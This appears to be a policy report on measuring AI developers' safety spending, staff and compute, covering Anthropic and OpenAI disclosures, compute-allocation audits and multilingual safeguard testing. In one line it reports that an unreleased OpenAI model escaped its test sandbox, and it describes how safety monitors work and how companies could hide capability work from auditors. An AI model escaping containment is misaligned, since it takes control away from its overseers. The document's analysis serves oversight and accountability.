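A company that wants to sell shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. Anthropic's prospectus was a chance to learn how much the company spends on safety, because investors expect detailed figures and a company can face legal action over false ones.

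*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a September draft of the filing. About 80 of the 261 pages in the draft's main body were about risks, and 48 were about the business. Anthropic called safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it has to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It also warned that the returns on safety investment were unclear, but did not disclose how much it spent on safety research.

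Anthropic's public IPO filing of 26 October contains totals that a safety budget could be compared with. According to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Computing and infrastructure made up $8.95 billion of that. If Anthropic had spent $500 million on safety in those six months (an invented figure), it could have reported this as either 2.9% of all operating costs or 6.2% of operating costs excluding computing and infrastructure.

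The October filing also presented safety to investors as a business risk. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes its warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In the same list of risks, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. These disclosures are useful, but investors would need a budget to judge how much of its money the company spent on safety.

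### A hundred people move to safety

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive published a proposal for AI legislation and described steps the company was taking voluntarily, including reassigning staff (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for users, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

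Other reports describe the same people slightly differently. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes more than 100 "technical employees" moving to "safety-related projects", while *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes more than 100 engineers joining the company's "safety team". A count of safety staff by main team would include an engineer who joins a safety team but might miss one who takes on a safety project without changing teams.

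Readers also need to know how many safety staff Anthropic had before. Another 100 people would be an 84% increase if Glass.ai's figure of 119 was right and still current, but only 10% if Anthropic already had 1,000. In September, Amodei had written only that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

The reassignment is still better evidence than a general statement about priorities, because those people can no longer spend all their time making models more capable. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic reported in mid-2027 how many of them were still doing safety work. Tech Trenches points out, in discussing another of Amodei's commitments, that the company decides where capabilities work ends and safety work begins. The company also decides who counts as safety staff, until someone outside it sets the definition.

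### The one-third proposal

Some researchers want a minimum level of safety spending as well as disclosure. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and others, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The researchers repeated the call in *Science* in 2024.

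The best argument for a minimum is that it would apply to competitors too. A company that moves a third of its researchers to safety may fall behind one that doesn't, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus. If every company has to do it, none loses ground to the others. Amodei makes a similar argument for legislation in general. According to Mathur, he thinks voluntary commitments are insufficient because a single company that ignores safety standards could put the public at risk. The five principles he proposes for a law cover risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators based inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and the pace of development, but they don't include a minimum for safety spending.

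Companies can easily meet a required share of safety spending by relabelling existing work. Suppose Cedar has a research and development budget of $600 million, excluding compute, and must spend a third of it, $200 million, on safety. It spends $65 million on alignment research and dangerous-capability evaluations. If it also counts the $80 million it spends on refusal training and classifiers and the $70 million it spends on security, its total reaches $215 million, and it complies with the rule without doing any more safety work. A regulator could exclude security, but then companies would have a reason to neglect it.

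A company can also spend a lot of money badly, as the invented company Alder did on its English-only fraud classifier, and small teams sometimes achieve a great deal. According to Mint, a core team of roughly a dozen people, at a company of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that earned Google DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize. Olson cites this as an example of work that gets a lot of publicity but has few staff, and adds that one person was the main author of the 84-page guidelines for Anthropic's model Claude. But guidelines have to be consistent, so having one main author may improve them. It would be more worrying if only one person were testing whether Claude followed them.

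A required minimum for safety staff or spending makes efficient companies look worse. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that Amodei considers this typical of what AI tools are now finding across the industry. A company that uses AI to find and fix security issues may need fewer security engineers than one that does it by hand, so a rule based on headcount would favour the company working by hand. A rule based on spending has the same problem unless the AI's running costs count as safety spending.

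One third is also a judgement about priorities, since nobody has calculated how much work the risks require. It may be far too much for a company whose models are years behind the frontier and too little for one about to release a model it can't reliably control. For these reasons, a fixed minimum seems a poor rule for now. The objections are much weaker against a duty to report, because it doesn't require a company to reach any particular figure.

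### What a trend can reveal

Differences in definition mostly affect comparisons between companies. A company that uses the same definition every year can still be compared with itself. If Cedar had 35 people testing for dangerous capabilities last year and has 20 now, readers can see that the team shrank without knowing whether Birch would have counted them the same way.

A sudden cut in safety staff is the most useful warning because it can show up in staff records within weeks, while the resulting harm may take years to appear or may never become public. The company may have a good explanation, such as software that now does part of the job, but a regulator that sees the cut can ask for evidence that the software works.

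A falling share is a weaker warning because the company may just be growing. Anthropic had approximately 1,000 employees in November 2024 and about 5,300 by the time of its filing, according to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. If it had employed 100 safety staff in 2024 and 300 in 2026 (both invented figures), the number would have tripled while the share fell from 10% to 5.7%. Whether that is a problem depends on what the other new employees do. Extra engineers building more capable models probably create a lot of new work for alignment researchers, while extra salespeople create little. A useful report therefore gives the number of technical staff as well as the total.

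Dividing figures from different dates can also mislead. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives 5,300 employees in total at the end of September. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.2%, but Anthropic was growing quickly and could have hired many safety staff in those six months.

### A reporting line with a fixed definition

A regulator could avoid most of these problems with one short requirement:

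AI developers should report the average number of full-time equivalent employees over the year in each of five categories: alignment research; dangerous-capability evaluations; refusal training and misuse classifiers; trust and safety; and security of models and weights. They should divide the hours of anyone who does several jobs, counting no hour twice, and list contractors separately. They should exclude lobbying, public relations and general product quality. They should also report spending for each category, excluding compute, and give total employees and total technical staff, also as full-time equivalents averaged over the year. If a definition changes, they should recalculate last year's figures. They should explain any fall of more than 20% in a category.

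Cedar's report might then look like this:

| Category | Employees last year | Employees this year | Contractors this year | Spending this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 50 | 40 | 0 | $40 million |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 35 | 20 | 5 | $25 million |
| Refusal training and classifiers | 100 | 110 | 200 | $80 million |
| Trust and safety | 85 | 80 | 400 | $32 million |
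| Security of models and weights | 30 | 100 | 20 | $70 million |
| **All five** | **300** | **350** | **625** | **$247 million** |
| Technical staff | 600 | 800 | | |
| All employees | 1,500 | 2,000 | | |

If Cedar reported only a total, it could truthfully say that its safety staff grew by 17%. The breakdown by category shows that security accounts for more than the whole increase and that the other four categories together fell from 270 people to 250. It also shows that the number of evaluators fell by 43% while technical staff grew by a third, so Cedar would have to explain why.

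The five categories also let readers apply their own definition of safety. A reader concerned mainly with catastrophic risks can add the first two rows and get 60 people, or 3% of employees, while one who considers security ordinary business spending can leave it out. The regulator doesn't have to choose one definition, as long as every company sorts its staff the same way.

Companies could still overstate their safety staff somewhat. Cedar's figure of 110 people working on refusal training and classifiers includes 50 full-time equivalents from engineers who mainly do other work, and managers estimated those engineers' hours. If the managers had guessed 20% of the engineers' time instead of 10%, the figure would be 160. The regulator could reduce this problem by having companies report full-time safety staff and shared staff separately. It could then check the full-time staff against the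 payroll and treat the shared hours as a rough estimate.

Collecting the figures would take some work in the first year, mostly in deciding how to count staff who split their time between safety and other work. After that, a company would mainly have to update a spreadsheet. Companies with thousands of employees already know who works in which team, and any company that sets a safety budget must have some idea of what it spends.

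## Counting the compute used for safety

Cedar's report leaves out compute, which can cost a frontier developer more than its entire staff. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. If a regulator asks how much of a developer's compute went to safety, chip-hours are usually a better unit than dollars. If the rent for a chip falls by a third, a safety team's compute bill can fall by a third while its experiments stay the same size.

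Compute is also scarce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also says in the filing that demand has historically exceeded capacity. So when a safety team uses a chip for an hour, another team or a paying customer probably wanted that hour. A company can hire 50 safety researchers and still give them too few chips to run their experiments, and a headcount would not reveal the shortage.

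Chip use is easier to record than staff time. The software that assigns jobs to chips must track which chips each job uses and for how long, so nobody has to guess, as Cedar's managers did for engineers who spend a tenth of their time on safety. But the software does not record what each job was for, so someone still has to decide whether it was safety work.

Teams inside a company compete for compute. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) quotes a person familiar with OpenAI's research who described original work outside the central teams as "increasingly political". Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, rejected that description and said that long-term, foundational research accounted for most of OpenAI's compute and investment. The dispute was not specifically about safety, but it shows how readily a company will cite a compute share when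 criticized. Outsiders could not check Chen's claim or tell what he counted as foundational.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team meant to use this compute never received that much and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Fortune.

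The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Fortune that a shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained publicly after resigning that his team had been "sailing against the wind".

Outsiders would have struggled to check the pledge even with access to OpenAI's records. "Secured" could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. "Over four years" set no amount for the first year, so a company that had delivered almost nothing after ten months could say it had three years left. "To date" based the amount on the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 capacity would be about 2% of the 2025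 capacity (20% ÷ 9), although many people probably remember the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

Promising a specific number of chip-hours per quarter would have avoided all three problems. The team itself could then have pointed out a missed quarter within months.

### OpenAI's shift in 2026

OpenAI moved resources towards safety again in August 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where engineers test it. OpenAI's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the highest cybersecurity risk level in OpenAI's safety framework.

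Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Heath that the company had redirected a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, according to The Deep View. "Significant" could mean 2% of OpenAI's compute or 20%. As with Anthropic's reassigned staff, readers would also need the figure from before the change.

OpenAI did give one number, a compute increase of about 20% from its new monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The 20% is extra compute on top of the inference (running a trained model to produce answers) that OpenAI monitors. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* misstated this as AI companies devoting 20% of their resources to alignment problems, though the article itself corrects it.

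If monitored inference takes up 10% of a company's compute, the monitors use another 2%. If it takes up half, they use another 10%. Converting the 20% figure into a share of OpenAI's total compute therefore requires knowing how much of that compute goes to monitored inference.

The compute overhead also varies with the work. Xataka describes a system in which detectors that use little compute scan the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to AI agents, which use more. If the overhead fell to 10% next year, OpenAI might have built better detectors, or it might have set the existing ones to pass on fewer cases. Finding out which would require tests with planted violations.

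### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic published a proper percentage in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. It reports two safety shares:

- Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development.
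- Within the research done by AI itself, safety work used about 12% of the compute.

Both estimates come from a single sample week, 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of what counted as safety. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic calls the estimates conservative because, when compute advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work.

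The two percentages are shares of different totals, so it would be wrong to add them or treat them as a range. Suppose Anthropic used 1,000 units of research compute that week and AI did the research that used 250 of them (both figures are invented). Safety would have used 60 units overall, including 30 of the AI's 250. The other 30 would be only 4% of the remaining 750. One possible reason for such a gap is that the biggest training runs, which are capability work, are mostly not done by the AI on its own.

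Several news reports got the figures wrong. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. The figures were shares of research compute, not all compute, and covered a broad range of safety work, not just monitoring. The first error matters a good deal, because if research took up 70% of Anthropic's compute, 6% of research compute would be about 4% of the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* got the 6% figure right but reported the 12% as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, which has nothing to do with safety. Journalists would make fewer such mistakes if companies always printed the total next to the percentage.

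One week's figure is a poor basis for judging a company. Suppose Cedar's safety teams use 60 units of research compute every week, out of a total that starts at 1,000. When a training run that uses 500 units ends, Cedar switches those chips to serving customers. The safety share of research compute doubles from 6% to 12%, although the safety teams' work hasn't changed. A company that could choose which week to report would choose one between training runs. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, which should reduce this problem. It also plans to give outside evaluators placed in the company access to the underlying data.

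A low share of compute also does not prove a lack of effort. Infobae reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research often needs less compute than large training runs, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that some of it relies more on human expertise. An engineer who spends a month reading through an agent's logs, for example, uses almost no chip-hours. But expertise can make up for only some of the missing compute. If a company spends 70% of its research budget on compute and 30% on people, and gives safety 6% of the compute, it would have to devote about 97% of its staff budget to safety to reach the one-third of research spending that Bengio, Hinton and others called for.

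### Logging every job

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed that companies publish how they divide all their compute and have an auditor check it. The proposal's main aim is to slow down, or "pace", the development of more capable AI, and measuring safety work is secondary. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that nearly every plan for pacing needs such a record, because without one a company that agreed to restrict its research could break the agreement on chips that nobody was watching.

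The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log lists the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. If an AI agent started the job, the log also identifies the agent and links to any further jobs that job started. For customer use, the log lists the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company will use the text in training. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has agreed by contract to keep none of the customer's data.

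Next, the company converts its chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. If Cedar's safety teams run 1,000 old chips and its capability teams run 1,000 new ones that are two and a half times as powerful, safety has half of the chips but 29% of the compute (1,000 ÷ 3,500). A raw chip count would overstate safety's share at any company that gives its safety teams older hardware. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios, since a company could also choose ratios that favor it.

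Then people and AI software sort the jobs. Any job that improves capabilities counts as capability work, including training, experiments to improve algorithms, and generating or filtering data. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle because chips were broken, held in reserve or not yet in use.

Every two weeks, the company publishes the results, its method, an estimate of the error, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it did not count as capability work. It picks these projects at random, and those that use more compute are more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor checks the disclosure, which also lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. If a tenth of the compute not counted as capability work really went to capability work, the chance that all 30 descriptions missed it would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If only a fiftieth did, the chance of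 missing it in one report would be about 55%, but some of it would almost certainly appear over a year of 26 reports. Readers would still have to recognise it from a short description.

Reports this frequent would reveal some of the company's secrets. Competitors could infer from a sudden jump in research compute that the company had started a large training run. A regulator could receive the fortnightly figures and let the company publish quarterly averages, which would be less revealing and less sensitive to one unusual week.

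No one has yet settled how to count the compute used for safety. When Larsen and Dean posted their proposal on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, they wrote that they had published quickly and were not very confident in any given detail. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to decide which activities to count or how to report them, even for the compute and cost thresholds that determine which models a law regulates.

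### Four safety shares from one table

Dean and Larsen illustrate the disclosure with an example, which does not describe any real company.

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

They add the 2% to the capabilities total, bringing it to 66%, because those conversations help train later models. The table has no line for safety. The closest is "Other research", which is only a proxy because it contains whatever the company did not count as capability work. It could include work on a cheaper billing system, and it leaves out safety research that also makes models more capable.

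Even if all of the other research were safety research, the company could calculate its safety share in at least four ways.

| What counts as safety | What it is divided by | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Other research | All research | 4 ÷ 68 | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | All research and classifiers | 8 ÷ 72 | 11% |

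A company's press office would presumably prefer the 11% figure, while a critic would prefer 4%. Anthropic's 6% was calculated in a way closest to the second row, so a competitor that announced 11% using the fourth row's method would look almost twice as committed even if it divided its compute the same way.

The total also depends on which chips are counted. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run AI developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether that capacity belongs in the developer's total. The developer earns money from it but may not be able to reassign the chips to research. If a cloud partner's chips added a quarter to the compute in the example, safety's share would fall from 4% to 3.2%. Outsiders can estimate the total, as Epoch AI does for five large developers, but they depend on the company to disclose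 how much of it goes to safety.

Dean and Larsen's second example shows what the same company would report after moving compute away from capabilities research. Customers now get 51% of compute, classifiers 11%, capabilities research 19% and other research 11%. Idle chips still account for 7%, and customer use that feeds training for about 1%. Other research has nearly tripled as a share of all compute, from 4% to 11%, while its share of research compute has grown more than sixfold, from 5.9% to 37%.

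Much of that second increase comes from the cut in capability research. If the company had made the cut and left other research at 4%, the safety share of research compute would still have risen to 17% (4 ÷ 23), with no extra compute for safety. Slowing capability research may also make people safer, but readers should be able to distinguish it from an increase in safety research.

The classifiers' share also nearly triples, mainly because there is more customer use to scan. Their compute is about 19% of customers' compute before the change and 21% after it, counting the customer use that feeds training. A company that included classifiers in its safety share could therefore raise the figure just by selling more. It could also lower the figure by building a classifier that caught the same misuse with half the compute. The classifiers' detection rate and the share of conversations they scan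 are much more informative than the compute they use.

Research teams are different because it is hard to find out what they achieved, so it is useful to know how much compute they received. A developer should report the compute used for safety research and for classifiers separately, each as a share of all its compute. It should also publish the total used for research so that readers can calculate the other shares. It should give the amounts in chip-hours too, because in a growing company the amount can rise while the share falls, as with headcounts.

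### Research that improves both

The hardest jobs to classify are those that improve both safety and capability. Suppose Cedar trains an agent to follow instructions more closely. The agent becomes less likely to delete a customer's files without permission, and it finishes more tasks, so Cedar can charge more for it. The project is therefore both safety work and commercial work.

The rule for counting projects that improve both safety and capability can triple the share of compute reported as safety research. In one fortnight, Cedar uses 100,000 chip-hours for research. Of these, 85,000 go to projects that improve only capability, 5,000 to projects that improve only safety, and 10,000 to projects that improve both. The safety share is 5% if Cedar leaves out the projects that improve both and 15% if it counts them all. Projects whose main purpose is safety use 4,000 of those 10,000 chip-hours,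 and adding only these to the safety total gives 9%.

- Under Dean and Larsen's rule, any gain in capability makes a project capability work, so the safety share is 5%.
- Anthropic counts a project as capability work if it serves both purposes equally, which suggests that it counts mainly safety projects as safety. That would make the share 9%.
- If Cedar counts everything that helps safety, the share is 15%.

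Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend a strict rule because they think labeling a harmless project as capability work is much better than letting capability work escape the label. They expect a company under a cap to look for any exception. They also want a definition that reasonable experts would apply the same way, even when they disagree about a project's usefulness. The simplest such definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield reject it, partly because it would prevent companies from spending their remaining compute on improving safety.

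That reasoning works well for a cap on capability research but less well for a safety disclosure. Under the strict rule, Cedar gets no credit for making its agent less likely to delete files. To improve its figure, a company might move chips from such a project to one that nobody would use in a product, which could leave its customers less safe. If an arbitrary split were used instead, such as counting half of each mixed project, Cedar would report 10%, and readers couldn't tell how much of that came from mixed projects.

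The better solution is to give mixed work a separate line. Cedar would report 5% for safety alone, 10% for both and 85% for capability alone. A regulator enforcing a cap could add the last two, and someone who thought Cedar deserved credit for the mixed work could add the first two. Companies would still argue about which line a project belonged on, but an error would usually move it only one line, so capability work would rarely be counted as safety alone.

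### What an audit could miss

Projects can end up in the wrong category without anyone lying. If Cedar reserves chips for safety and those chips are easier to get, a team in a hurry has a reason to describe its experiment as a robustness study. The manager who approves it may half believe the description. Across a few hundred projects, this could raise the share of compute counted as safety while the research stayed much the same.

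A company could also deliberately mislabel work, or run it on someone else's chips so that it never entered the log. Dean and Larsen consider these two among the most worrying weaknesses, and they recommend that each report state explicitly that the company did neither. A false statement would be easier to punish than a vague category. They suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated law, which would carry stronger penalties. They expect that chief executives and boards would check the figures more carefully if they could be held accountable for them. Some employees might still hide work from the leadership.

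Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had those reasons. That would be accurate enough to verify a slowdown. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, an auditor could easily distinguish a company that uses 66% of its compute on capabilities from one that uses 20%.

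The same error would be far too large for a safety share. In Dean and Larsen's first example, other research accounts for only 4% of compute in total, so with that error the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%. An auditor could reduce the uncertainty by checking the jobs labelled as safety one by one, since there is much less of that work to examine. The auditor would mainly have to confirm that those jobs are really safety work, which is easier than proving that no capability work is hidden elsewhere in the company.

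### An economic model of who gives up the compute

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes required compute allocations for safety, which raises the question of whether customers or capability researchers should give up the chips. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model to compare the two options. The model describes an imagined future, so its results are not measurements.

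Gan's hypothetical company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over the next 18 months, its models advance from automating programming to outperforming top experts, while its total compute doubles every six months. Halving the share of compute for capability research slows progress to about 71% of its previous pace (1 ÷ √2).

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up each month a capable model is in use, and part comes with each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk. A regulator tries to minimize the total risk under two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months, and no advance in capability can be delayed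 by more than 12 months.

With those assumptions, taking compute from customers and spending more of it on safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Spending early helps because knowledge gained in the first months reduces the risk in every later month. Taking compute from capability researchers as well would improve these results by less than one percentage point.

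The starting probabilities are assumptions, and Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario built from judgements about risk. The reductions also depend on how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge, which nobody has measured. The model is useful for showing which facts would change the answer about who should give up compute, but a regulator should not cite it as evidence that a certain number of chip-hours would prevent a catastrophe.

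One of those facts is how a company divides its compute now. In the basic version of the model, it is cheaper to take compute from customers than from capability research, provided customers can use all the chips that capability research frees when it ends. The reverse is true once capability research takes up more than about 64% of compute. Gan notes that in one frontier company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers. On those accounts, it would be cheaper to take the compute from capability research, the opposite of the result for the model's imaginary company. To use such a model, a regulator would first need to know how each developer actually divides its compute, calculated in the same way for all of them.

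## Whether safeguards work in every language

A company can devote a third of its research compute to safety and still protect mainly the people who write to it in English. Totals for money, staff and chips aren't broken down by language, so a developer has to test its safeguards in each language to show whom they protect. Researchers have run such tests for several years and found wide gaps between languages in some models and almost none in others.

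### Why safeguards weaken outside English

A model learns a language from text, and developers can collect far more text in English than in Yoruba. They disclose little about how much of their training data is in each language. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the data as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage" and substantial amounts of other languages. That description could apply whether Yoruba made up one word in a thousand or one in a million.

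Poor understanding of a language only partly explains why a model may fail to refuse harmful requests in it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined models' internal activity as they read requests in 23 languages. This activity usually still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request produced a stronger signal of harm than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. The models refused harmful requests less often in languages with little training text, where the signal was weaker and probably too weak to trigger a refusal that they had learned mostly from English examples.

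Developers may therefore be able to fix much of the problem by training on more refusal examples, without first teaching the model much more Yoruba. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained models on harmful and harmless prompts in dozens of languages. The models resisted attacks better and refused fewer harmless requests.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) explains that classifiers can also score well in English and much worse in other languages because their builders never tried them in those languages. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested how well classifiers sort prompts in ten African languages into safe and unsafe. About half the prompts were unsafe, so guessing would score around 50%. Nearly half of the specialised classifiers scored 53% or less. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while most of the others flagged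 too many harmless ones. The team then trained a small classifier on African data, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size.

Developers may not notice such failures if they only translate their English tests. Translating a prompt about a fake message from an American bank into Swahili doesn't test whether the model will imitate a Kenyan mobile-money service. Writing local prompts requires native speakers who are willing to work with disturbing material, and Neuwinger and colleagues note that recruiting them is slow and expensive. AI models can't easily replace them, because a well-trained model often refuses to translate a harmful prompt.

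### A joint test in ten languages

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, a 2025 survey by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, covered nearly 300 publications and found a persistent and growing language gap in the research, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026). The gap means that nobody may have looked for a weakness in a particular language. It does not show that the models themselves are getting worse, because the survey covers only what researchers study. According to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), the survey also calls for researchers to document which languages they cover and to measure safety across them.

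Governments have tried to develop a common method. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore-led test by members of an international network of AI safety institutes. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) explained in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* that the test was held because training and testing centred on English may leave gaps in other languages.

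The institutes started with 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. They translated these prompts, in whole or in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered them. An AI judge marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the language checked its decisions.

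On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The institutes did not disclose which was which. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and none was more than about 10 to 15% behind. The gap depended heavily on the type of harm, which a developer would hide by reporting one gap for all harms. On jailbreaks, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, results in English were worse than in the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

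Both models are now old, and the institutes ran most of the tests only once, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. The institutes' problems with the method are more useful to know about, because a developer testing today's models will have most of them too.

The AI judge was unreliable in several languages. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often, the model had begun the disputed answer with a warning and then provided the harmful information anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it also explained what the test would need. Without human review, errors this common could easily hide the difference between a violation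 rate of 1% and one of 8%.

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in Korean when they compared panels of three AI judges with human reviewers in *ROK-FORTRESS*. The panel that did best on the original English prompts scored 0.88 out of 1 on them, but only 0.75 on Korean prompts about Korean institutions. For their main results, they used a different panel, whose scores varied less between the two languages.

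Canada's team found that translation software kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to make many corrections. The team wrote the prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts about misuse no longer made sense. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models avoided blunt refusals, which would be impolite, so software that counts phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss some refusals.

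### What newer models do

In 2023, *All Languages Matter* found a large safety gap between English and other languages for ChatGPT. The gap is small for some recent models. Neuwinger and colleagues translated 200 harmful English requests and tested open models in up to 60 languages. The table shows how often six of these models gave a harmful answer and how often they refused harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmful answers, original English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless prompts refused |
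|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

In English, Olmo ranked among the safest of the six models and Llama ranked as the most dangerous. After translation, Olmo gave harmful answers most often, while Llama gave them less often than it had in English. A developer therefore can't estimate how often a model will give harmful answers in other languages by adding a few points to its English rate.

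GPT-OSS almost never gave a harmful answer, but it refused nearly a third of the prompts labeled harmless. The true share of wrongful refusals is probably lower, because human reviewers agreed with the "harmless" label only 65% of the time. Even so, GPT-OSS refused several times as many of these prompts as the other models. A low violation rate doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model that refused every prompt would have a rate of zero in every language.

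Azime and colleagues also tested newer commercial models, using situations from the countries where people speak each language. Three native speakers from the country checked each situation, and each language had about 1,000 test prompts. An AI judge scored a selection of models on how safely they handled the prompts and how well they wrote.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
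|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
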